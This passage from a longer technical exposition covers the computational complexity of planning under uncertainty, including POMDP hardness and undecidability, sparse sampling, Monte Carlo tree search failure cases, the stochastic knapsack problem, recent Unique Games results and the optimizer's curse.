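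A computer can calculate the player's best chance with little memory, because it can explore one line of play at a time and store only one partial result for each variable. This puts the problem in PSPACE, although the search may take exponential time.

Papadimitriou proved that the problem is also PSPACE-complete. This is easiest to understand when the player must be certain of winning. The player then has to be ready for every sequence of coin tosses, just as if a hostile opponent were choosing them, and the same logic game against a hostile opponent was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Papadimitriou's harder result was that the problem doesn't become easier when the player only wants to win more than half the time.

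These games end after a number of moves no larger than the length of their description. Without that limit, planning with compact rules is EXPTIME-complete, as Michael Littman showed in the 1990s. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ states, and linear programming over all of them solves the problem in exponential time. The proof that nothing much faster is possible also replaces an opponent with a coin. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had shown in 1981 that two-player games using a polynomial amount of memory can encode any computation that takes exponential time. The problem is just as hard if a coin makes one player's moves and the other player has to win with certainty. A step counter stored in the features guarantees that each game ends, since 100 yes-or-no features can count to about $10^{30}$.

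Backgammon is also hard when generalized to an arbitrarily large board and any number of pieces. R. Teal Witter proved in *Backgammon Is Hard* (2021) that deciding whether a player can win is EXPTIME-hard when the dice and the opponent's strategy are unknown. This result describes how the work grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't apply to ordinary backgammon, where the board is fixed.

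### Hidden states

A POMDP with only a few states can still be hard to solve, because the best action may depend on every signal received so far. With two possible signals per step, there are about a billion possible histories after 30 steps and about $10^{30}$ after 100. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the states are listed explicitly and the horizon is at most the number of states.

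Their proof encodes the logic game as a POMDP. It starts with a random choice of one of the game's conditions, which the player doesn't see. The player's choices and coin flips then set the variables, and the hidden state records only which condition was picked and whether it has been satisfied yet. The player wins if that condition holds at the end. Since the player doesn't know which one was picked, the only way to be sure of winning is to satisfy all of them. A game with 100 variables and 400 conditions needs only tens of thousands of states, but solving the POMDP exactly means solving the logic game.

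If the player has no sensors, the problem drops to NP-complete. A policy is then just a list of actions, and a computer can quickly calculate how likely that list is to succeed, but finding the right list may still take a very long time.

In Yahtzee, the best moves can be computed in advance and stored in a table, so each decision takes only a quick lookup. This approach probably can't work for POMDPs in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, some POMDPs have no optimal policy that a machine could carry out with a polynomial amount of memory and time per step, even after unlimited preparation.

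### When no algorithm exists

If the horizon is unlimited, computing the best policy under hidden states is impossible, not just slow. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for a robot without sensors that needs a plan with a given chance of success. They announced the result in 1999 and published the full version in 2003. It also applies to POMDPs, because a robot without sensors is a special case of a POMDP in which the signals carry no information.

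The proof uses Alan Turing's theorem that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. It turns any program into a planning problem in which a good plan must spell out, action by action, a complete run of that program. If the program stops, such a plan exists. If it never stops, every attempt to spell out a complete run contains a false step or never ends, so no good plan exists. An algorithm that could always tell whether a good plan exists could therefore also tell whether any program stops.

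The robot's environment has to detect false steps with only a limited number of states. The main difficulty is checking that a number in the program's memory carries over correctly from one step to the next. This number can be arbitrarily large, so the environment doesn't have enough states to count it, but it can use coin tosses to check it.

Suppose that the plan writes a number first as $m$ marks and then as $n$ marks, and that $m$ should equal $n$. Let one contestant win if two tosses for each of the first marks all come up heads, or if the same happens for the second marks. Let a rival get two attempts, each of which succeeds if one toss for every mark in both groups comes up heads. Ignoring the tiny chance that one contestant succeeds in both ways, their chances of winning are roughly

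$$2^{-2m} + 2^{-2n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \times 2^{-(m+n)}.$$

The two are equal if $m = n$, and otherwise the first is larger. With 3 and 3 marks, both are 1/32, but with 3 and 4 marks, they are 5/256 and 4/256. The environment's state only has to record whether a tail has come up in each series of tosses, so a few states are enough, however large the numbers are.

Usually neither contestant wins, so the plan must repeat the run many times. If the first contestant wins noticeably more often than the second, the plan is probably not repeating a correct run of the program. Using more tosses per mark makes the difference as large as desired. If the program stops, the resulting planning problem has a plan that almost certainly succeeds; otherwise, every plan almost certainly fails.

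Madani, Hanks and Condon extended the result to POMDPs with discounted rewards. A computer can approximate the value of these problems as closely as we like by planning far enough ahead, because distant rewards hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, all the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the value. But the computer may never determine whether the exact value lies above a given threshold, because its estimates could keep getting closer to the threshold without showing whether the value is above it.

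Some families of POMDPs avoid the problem. Asadi and colleagues note that ergodic POMDPs are decidable. In these, roughly speaking, the starting point stops mattering in the long run.

### Teammates who can't communicate

Planning for a team whose members have separate information and can't share it is even harder than planning for one agent over a short horizon. The game in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and answer a referee's questions is a small example. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that the general problem is complete for NEXP, even when there are only two agents, every state is listed and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in exponential time.

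Their proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with colored tiles so that neighboring tiles match. The referee privately gives Alice the coordinates of one cell and Bob those of another, and each names a tile. If the cells are the same, they must name the same tile, and if the cells are neighbors, their tiles must match. With 20 binary digits per coordinate, the referee can quickly specify any cell in a grid of about a trillion.

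Alice and Bob can't talk once the questions begin, so they need to agree beforehand on an answer for every cell, and they can be sure of passing only if those answers form a valid covering of the whole grid. Finding an optimal joint policy is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. If they could talk, they could invent two matching tiles for each pair of questions. They share a goal and know the same rules, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from their separate information.

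### Proved limits and assumed ones

Some of these results prove that no fast algorithm exists, while others show only that a fast algorithm would have consequences most theorists consider unlikely.

| Problem | How the states are given | Complexity | Is a polynomial-time algorithm ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Listed | In P | No, one exists |
| Two players and chance, everything visible | Listed | In P | No, one has existed since November 2026 |
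| No sensors, short horizon | Listed | NP-complete | Only if P ≠ NP |
| POMDP, short horizon | Listed | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Game against nature, short horizon | Compact rules | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| MDP, unlimited horizon | Compact rules | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Team with separate information, short horizon | Listed | NEXP-complete | Yes |
| POMDP, unlimited horizon | Listed | Undecidable | Yes, and so is any other algorithm |

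The proved limits rely on a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. In the proof, a slower program simulates each faster program on some input and gives the opposite answer, so no faster program matches it on every input. Legg uses a similar idea to construct a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Because the theorem implies that P and EXPTIME differ, no future discovery can remove these limits.

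Much less is known about the classes between P and EXPTIME. Every problem in P is in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXPTIME. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of these classes must be larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about that week's AI proofs, expects a proof before long that they differ. Such a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE and would turn every "only if" in the table into a "yes". A proof that P equals NP would leave open whether PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

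Another widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already proved false. It concerns the logic game without the coin, in which the player only has to satisfy every condition. Trying all settings of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that when each condition has three parts, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c$ above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it with an algorithm that counts all the satisfying settings in subexponential time. Many published lower bounds depended on the hypothesis and now lack that support, though some may still be true. None of the results in the table relied on it.

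The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because a subexponential running time such as $2^{\sqrt n}$ still grows faster than any polynomial. It also has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Szeider also checked the theorem statement in OpenAI's computer-verified proof and found that it expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

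### Does the worst case matter?

A common objection to these hardness results is that they describe the worst case and real problems are usually much easier. Solved games give this objection some support. Compact descriptions and hidden cards both make planning much harder in general, yet computers have solved Yahtzee exactly and heads-up limit hold'em almost exactly.

Researchers have used smoothed analysis to prove a formal version of the objection for some problems. In smoothed analysis, an adversary designs the hardest possible instance, and then small random errors change its numbers. Asadi and colleagues applied this to two-player games without chance, adding independent noise to every reward. They proved that variants of policy iteration then take polynomial time on average. The bound grows as the noise shrinks, but halving the noise raises it by at most a constant factor. Their analysis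 depends on the gap between good and slightly worse moves, and noise makes very small gaps rare.

The guarantee covers the average running time, which makes it stronger than a guarantee of being fast with high probability. An algorithm could be fast on 99.9% of noisy instances and still have an exponential average running time because of the other 0.1%. Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. A smoothed polynomial-time result for mean-payoff games, announced in 2011, turned out to be wrong and was retracted.

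Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 result that policy iteration on MDPs can take more than polynomial time even after smoothing. Linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time even in the worst case, so the difficulty comes from policy iteration rather than from MDPs. No comparable theorem shows that the problems in the lower half of the table are easy in general.

Another difficulty is that "typical" has no meaning until someone specifies how problems arise. Adding noise to rewards may be a good model of a factory whose costs are only estimates, but it is a poor model of a logic puzzle, where conditions are either satisfied or not, or of a contest in which an opponent can look for instances that a particular program handles badly.

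Worst-case results limit what anyone can guarantee about a planning program. A program that accepts all compactly described MDPs and always gives the right answer must take more than polynomial time on some of them, even if it has solved every problem its users have tried. For sensorless planning with an unlimited horizon, any program will run forever or answer wrongly on some inputs. Its designers can add a rule for each failure they discover, but the program will still fail on other inputs.

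## How close to the best can approximate search get?

When an exact solution would take too long, a program can look for a good policy instead of the best one. For some problems, a fast algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best expected value. For others, no fast algorithm can guarantee even 1% of it unless P equals NP.

### Averaging simulated games

A program that knows the rules and the odds can compare two moves by playing out the game many times after each one and averaging the results. If a single result has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent results has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many playouts.

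Suppose two moves differ by 0.01 in expected value and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% margin of error on the difference shrinks to the size of the gap when

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.01, \qquad n \approx 77{,}000,$$

or roughly 80,000 trials of each move. Moves that differ by 0.001 need 100 times as many. The slot-machine player faced the same arithmetic but had to pay for every play. Simulated games cost only computing time, so here a faster computer does help, although a thousand times more computation reduces the error only about 32-fold.

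A simulation also gives the wrong value for a move if the simulated player plays badly later. In the three-roll die game, suppose the player has rolled a 4 and has two rolls left. A simulated player who decides at random whether to stop after the next roll averages 3.5, so rolling again looks worse than keeping the 4. With good play, rolling again is worth 4.25. More trials would only make the estimate of 3.5 more precise, so the search also has to find good choices for the later moves.

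### Sparse sampling

In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) showed how to choose near-optimal actions using a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

1. For each action, draw $C$ next states from the simulator.
2. Estimate the value of each of those states by repeating the whole procedure from there, with one step fewer to go. After $H$ steps, stop and use 0.
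3. For each action, average the $C$ estimates, discount the average by $\gamma$ and add the immediate reward.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

This is Bellman's equation with a sample average in place of the exact one:

$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s_i) \Big\}.$$

Kearns and colleagues proved that, for suitable $C$ and $H$, the resulting policy is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value from every state. The running time doesn't depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite. The algorithm only has to estimate the average value of the states an action can lead to, and a hundred samples can do that even if they miss most of those states. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

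Errors don't pile up out of control either. Suppose sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ at each level, and the estimates one level down are off by at most $\alpha_h$. Then

$$\alpha_{h+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_h).$$

Discounting reduces the inherited error at each level, so the total error stays below $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term that accounts for rewards beyond step $H$ and shrinks as $H$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sampling errors from all levels add up to less than ten times the error from one level.

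The computation grows exponentially with the horizon. With $k$ actions, $C$ samples per action and a horizon of $H$ steps, the tree of sampled futures has $(kC)^H$ leaves. Two actions, 100 samples per action and 20 steps give $200^{20}$ leaves, or about $10^{46}$. The proof uses far larger values of $C$ and $H$. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it uses about 9 trillion samples per action and 101 steps, so the number of leaves has more than 1,300 digits.

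The algorithm can save computation by drawing fewer samples deeper in the tree, where rewards count for less. One such scheme reduces the running time to about the square root of the original. The algorithm can also merge copies of the same state at the same depth, so the tree never grows wider than the number of reachable states.

But no method that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues describe a maze that branches in two at every step, with the only reward at one randomly chosen end. There is no hint of where the reward is, so any algorithm has to try a number of paths proportional to $2^H$. For 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million, far less than $10^{46}$. The result therefore allows much better algorithms than sparse sampling, but not one that handles long horizons with little computation in every problem.

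### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on terrible moves as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use, concentrates on the promising ones. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

- **Selection.** Starting from the current position, follow moves through the part of the tree built so far, favoring those that have done well or that the search has rarely tried.
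- **Expansion.** On leaving that part of the tree, add a new position to it.
- **Simulation.** Estimate the new position's value, for example by playing the rest of the game at random.
- **Backup.** Use the result to update the average of every move on the path.

The best-known selection rule, UCT, comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). It treats the moves in each position as slot machines and applies an upper confidence bound like the one Lai and Robbins used. In a position that the search has visited $N$ times, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

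$$\bar X_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar X_a$ is the move's average result so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose that $c = \sqrt 2$ and that after 100 visits, one move has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and another 0.5 over 20 tries. Their scores are about 0.94 and 1.18, so the search tries the second move next.

Unlike plain simulation, this method can correct its early mistakes. As the search learns which later moves are good, it chooses them more often, so the averages higher in the tree come to reflect good play. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that for any finite horizon, the probability of picking a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulated games grows.

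Shah (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, called their proof incomplete and proved convergence for a version whose exploration bonus grows with a power of $N$ instead of the logarithm of $N$. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Shah's proof covered only problems in which each action has only one possible result, and work from 2025 extended it to problems involving chance.

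A search that converges in the limit may do so quickly or very slowly. UCT converged quickly in the 2006 experiments, which used artificial two-player games without chance. When each move had two choices, making the game two moves longer quadrupled the number of possible games but only about doubled the number of simulated games needed. But Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, found a simple problem on which UCT is extraordinarily slow.

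In a version with 20 steps, the player can quit or continue at each step. Quitting at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, quitting at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1. Until the search finds that reward, every attempt to continue has given less than quitting at once, so the search mostly quits. It continues only when the exploration bonus outweighs the lower average, and it finds the reward of 1 only if this happens at all 20 steps in the same simulated game.

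Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the original proof. If $m_d$ is the number of visits to the position after $d$ continuations, they show that reaching the prize in a problem with $D$ steps requires

$$m_{d-1} \geq \exp\!\Big(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\Big).$$

They also show that the number of visits needed at least doubles with each step back towards the start. With $D = 20$, the position after four continuations therefore needs at least 32,768 visits. By the formula, the position after three needs at least $e^{32{,}768/800}$, or about $6 \times 10^{17}$, and the number for the position after two has more than 300 trillion digits. By comparison, trying every sequence of 20 choices once would take about a million attempts.

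The selection rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, does better but is still slow here. Orseau and Munos prove that the number of simulated games it needs grows at least doubly exponentially with $D$, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. They assume that the program's neural network rates both actions equally. With a network that favored continuing, the program could find the prize much sooner. A program could also escape the trap by never revisiting a line of play it has already finished, since nothing in this problem is random.

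Coquelin and Munos proposed safer rules, with worst-case losses that grow only exponentially with depth. One of these rules is so cautious that it samples two moves almost equally for a long time, even if one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0.

### Packing a knapsack with items of unknown size

Some problems involving chance have fast algorithms with guarantees that hold on every instance. In the stochastic knapsack problem, each item has a known value and a random size with known odds. The packer learns an item's size only by putting it in the knapsack, and can't take it out again. Packing ends when an item doesn't fit, and that item earns nothing. The same model describes jobs of uncertain length on a machine with a fixed deadline.

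Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, give an example with a capacity of 1 and three items worth 1 each. Item A has size 0.2 or 0.6, item B always has size 0.8, and item C has size 0.4 or 0.9, with equal odds in each case. The best fixed order earns 1.5 on average. A packer who reacts to what happens starts with A, then adds B if A turned out small and C if it turned out large. The second item fits for certain in the first case and half the time in the second, so this policy averages

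$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 1.75.$$

The ratio is $1.75/1.5 = 7/6$. The *adaptivity gap* is the largest such ratio over all instances, and it measures how much a decision-maker can lose by fixing the whole plan in advance.

Dean and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 4. Their fast algorithm finds a fixed order that always earns at least a quarter of what the best adaptive policy earns. The best adaptive policy can be too complicated to write down, because in some instances they describe, its decision tree needs about $10^{29}$ branches for 100 items.

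Their proof compares the fixed order with an easily computed upper limit on what any policy can earn. It counts any item larger than the knapsack as having size 1, the knapsack's capacity. Under any policy, the items tried then have a total size of at most 2, because all but the last fit and the last counts for at most 1. Replacing each random size with its average turns this size limit into a linear program, and no policy can earn more than the program's optimum. This simple version guarantees that the fixed order earns at least 7/32 of the best value, or about 22%, and a more elaborate linear program raises that to a quarter.

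A prophet who knows every item's size in advance would be a useless benchmark here. Suppose there are 100 items worth 1 each, and each is equally likely to have size 0 or a size slightly larger than the whole knapsack. The prophet packs only the size-0 items and averages 50. Anyone who learns an item's size only after packing it averages less than 1, because each item has a 50% chance of overflowing the knapsack and ending the process.

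In *Stochastic Knapsack*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) raised the lower bound on the adaptivity gap from 1.25 to about 1.37, so on some instances no fixed order achieves more than about 73% of the best possible value. The true gap is between about 1.37 and 4. They also report that efficient adaptive algorithms guarantee almost half of the best possible value.

The guarantees are weaker if one overflow forfeits everything, as when a drone's battery runs out before it gets home with its samples. For this version, Barak and Talgam-Cohen guarantee about 12% of the best value with a fixed plan. They guarantee about 15% with a policy that checks the remaining capacity at most a fixed number of times, regardless of how many items there are.

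### When even a poor approximation is hard

For POMDPs, where the state is hidden, there is no general guarantee of this kind unless complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could always earn some fixed fraction of the optimum, such as 50% or 1%. Their answer depends on what information the policy can use. The table assumes that the states are listed and no reward is negative. A short horizon means at most as many steps as there are states.

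| What the policy can use | Horizon | Can an algorithm guarantee a fixed fraction of the best such policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The latest signal | Short or unlimited | In polynomial time only if P = NP |
| The latest signal and the step number | Short | In polynomial time only if P = NP |
| All signals so far | Short | In polynomial time only if P = PSPACE |
| The step number, or all signals so far | Unlimited, scored by average reward per step | No, however long it runs |

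The third row is about estimating the optimal *value* rather than finding a policy, because a policy that depends on all past signals may be too long for a fast algorithm to output. The result in the last row strengthens the undecidability result of Madani, Hanks and Condon, whose construction already separates near-certain success from near-certain failure. It doesn't apply to discounted rewards.

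The proof for policies without sensors shows how a small difference becomes a huge one. In a logic puzzle with 20 conditions, the environment secretly picks one that the player has to satisfy, as in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's proof. Here the game lasts 400 rounds, each with a new random pick, and the player earns 1 only by passing all of them.

If the puzzle has a solution, the player can repeat it in every round and earn 1 for certain. If it has none, at least one condition fails in every round, so the chance of passing them all is at most

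$$\Big(\frac{19}{20}\Big)^{400} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum would find a policy worth at least 0.01 in the first case, but no such policy exists in the second. Running it would therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem in general.

Lusena and colleagues found that even a policy of average quality can be hard to find. If a fast algorithm could always find a policy based only on the latest signal that does at least as well as the average of all such policies, P would equal NP.

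Allowing a fixed loss instead of a fixed fraction doesn't help if rewards can be arbitrarily large, because multiplying every reward by a million leaves the problem essentially unchanged but makes a loss of 5 points negligible. Some guarantees are possible when rewards have a ceiling. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result that allows a fixed loss when the total reward is at most 1 and only a limited number of states produce the same signal.

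### What the Unique Games theorem settles

A proof from 2026 determines the best possible guarantee for many problems that don't involve chance. In a unique game, a player colors the points of a network to satisfy as many links as possible. Each link has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If all the links can be satisfied, the problem is easy, because the color of one point determines the colors of all the points connected to it. If some links must fail, working out colors from one point doesn't work, because following one bad link gives wrong colors from there on.

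Roughly, Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even a poor approximation is then extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact statement. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a fixed set of colors for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where at least a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the links can be satisfied from those where at most a $\delta$ fraction can. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish networks where at least 99% of the links can be satisfied from those where at most 1% can, unless P equals NP.

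Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. Before the proof, the best limit that assumed only P ≠ NP was 16/17, or about 94.1%, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The conjecture was already known to imply that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.8%, so the proof makes that the limit if P ≠ NP. The proof also implies that, under the same assumption, a technique called semidefinite programming gives the best ratio that any efficient algorithm can guarantee for a large class of constraint problems.

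Another consequence concerns logic puzzles with conditions of different lengths. A random setting of the variables satisfies a three-part condition with probability 7/8, and longer conditions more often. But Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee 7/8 when short and long conditions are mixed. With conditions of up to five parts, the best possible guarantee is below 87.42%. Their proof assumed both the conjecture and P ≠ NP, but only P ≠ NP is now needed.

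All of these problems are deterministic. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines a unique game as a fixed network with fixed rules, and nothing random happens after the player chooses the colors. The new limits also apply to any problem involving chance that contains one of these problems as a special case. But the theorem doesn't settle whether efficient algorithms can earn more than half of the best value in the stochastic knapsack problem, or more than 67.8% of the philosopher's average when assigning taxis.

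### Why practical programs often do better

The hard instances in these proofs are constructed to be difficult. The maze contains no clues to where its reward is, the 20-step problem rewards quitting until the end, and the POMDPs have logic puzzles built into them. Many real problems are easier because good positions often resemble each other, different sequences of moves lead to the same state, and a little memory can replace a long history. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze with hidden states where an optimal policy needs to remember only one bit. They also stress that their results don't rule out fast algorithms that come close to the optimum on many instances.

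In Pape's 2026 experiment with Yahtzee, the best learning agent averaged about 95% of the optimum, though no theorem guarantees this. Yahtzee is one game of modest size, and the result doesn't show how a similar agent would do in a game that nobody has solved.

A program can sometimes prove that it did well on a particular problem, even if this couldn't be guaranteed beforehand. It needs an upper limit on the optimum that is easier to compute than the optimum itself, such as the linear program for the knapsack or the prophet's average. In the die game, keeping any 4 or more averages 4.625, and the prophet averages 4.958. These two averages show, without computing the optimal policy, that keeping any 4 or more earns at least 93% of the optimum, and it actually earns 99%.

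## Can more computation make decisions worse?

Suppose that a program computes the true expected value of every policy on a list and picks the policy with the highest value. Adding policies to the list can't make the choice worse, because adding numbers to a set never lowers its maximum. This argument requires that the model of the problem is correct, that the program evaluates each policy exactly, and that computing uses no time or other resources. If any of these conditions fails, extra computation can lower the average payoff.

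### Looking too far ahead with a poor model

Jiang, Singh and Tewari note in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, with an accurate model, planning fewer steps ahead than the problem calls for saves computation but risks a worse plan. If the planner has to estimate the model from a few observations, however, planning fewer steps ahead can give a better policy.

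For example, suppose action A pays $1 at once. Action B pays nothing now but has a 10% chance of leading to a $4 prize one step later, so it is worth 40 cents on average. A planner that considers only the immediate payoff always takes the dollar. A planner that looks one step further must estimate the probability of the prize from past tries. If it has tried B only twice, it has a 19% chance of having won the prize at least once. In that case it estimates the probability at 50% or more, values B at $2 or more, and makes the wrong choice. After 20 tries, the chance of this mistake is about 1%. But if the true probability of the prize were 50%, the planner that considers only the immediate payoff would choose wrongly every time.

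Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the general effect as overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data that won't recur. For a fixed set of rewards, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If the planner ignores the future, the only such policy, barring ties, is to take the highest immediate reward. The count never falls as the planner gives more weight to the future. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. As the count grows, a poor policy is more likely to look best in a small sample.

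Let $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ be the problem's true discount factor and $\gamma$ the one used for planning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner has seen each action $n$ times in each state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

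Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of possible optimal policies. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which is zero when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The formula shows the direction of each effect but greatly exaggerates its size. With 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, full-length planning would need about 27 million observations of each action in each state to bring the bound down to 10, a tenth of the highest possible value.

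Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the idea directly on 1,000 random MDPs of this size, with a true discount factor of 0.99, or a horizon of about 100 steps. For each MDP, they estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, then solved the estimated models exactly with different discount factors. The best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps, and rose as the data increased. Random transitions quickly wipe out the effects of any one action, so looking far ahead probably helped little in these problems. In a problem with important delayed effects, such a short horizon could be disastrous.

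The planner can choose its horizon by holding back some of the data and checking which discount factor does best on the held-back part. In the experiments, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data. So extra computation helped when the planner used it to test plans rather than to look further ahead.

### The optimizer's curse

Even with a correct model, a program may only be able to estimate the value of each option. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even if each estimate, taken alone, is too high as often as it is too low.

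Suppose that $n$ options are equally good and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with standard deviation $s$. The largest error is below $xs$ only if all $n$ errors are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single error is below $xs$. With 10 options, this probability reaches one half when $\Phi(x) = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933$, or $x \approx 1.50$. The largest error is therefore above $1.5s$ half the time. Its average is

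$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. This comes to $1.54s$ for 10 options, $2.51s$ for 100 and $3.24s$ for 1,000. A company that compares 1,000 equally good projects, with errors of $1 million each, will overrate the winner by about $3.2 million on average.

The company will be disappointed, but it hasn't made a bad choice, because all the projects were equally good. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses this distinction. The curse in its basic form is too much optimism about the chosen option, which may still be the best one available.

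Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives both figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original article understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of 1.

| Spacing between true values (in units of $s$) | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment (in units of $s$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
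| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

A longer search can also make the choice itself worse if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose one option is known to be worth 1, and the others are worth 0 but are estimated with a standard error of 1. With one such alternative, the program wrongly prefers it 16% of the time, and its choices are worth 0.84 on average. With ten, at least one looks better than the safe option 82% of the time, and the average falls to 0.18. With a hundred, the program almost never picks the safe option.

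The optimism also adds up over a series of decisions. If a plan contains ten choices, each between two equally good options with separate estimates, each choice adds about $0.56s$ of optimism, so the whole plan looks about $5.6s$ better than it is. Ordinary random errors would partly cancel out over ten steps, but this bias doesn't.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. If true values are spread around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has standard error $s$, the corrected value is

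$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m).$$

The less reliable an estimate is, the closer the formula moves it to the mean. Suppose projects are usually worth 8, give or take 3. Project A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and project B has an estimate of 14 with an error of 5. The corrected values are 9.8 for A and about 9.6 for B, so A is the better choice. If both estimates had the same error, the correction would make them less optimistic but wouldn't change their ranking.

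If the prior is correct, these corrected values are the true averages given everything the program knows. Considering more options then can't lower the average payoff, ignoring the time and other resources used for computing. If the prior is wrong, this is no longer guaranteed.

### When looking deeper misleads

Chess programs usually can't search to the end of the game. They search some number of moves ahead, score the positions there with a rough evaluation, and work backward, assuming each player makes the best move. This procedure is called minimax. In the early 1980s, researchers found games in which searching further ahead with minimax led to worse play, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

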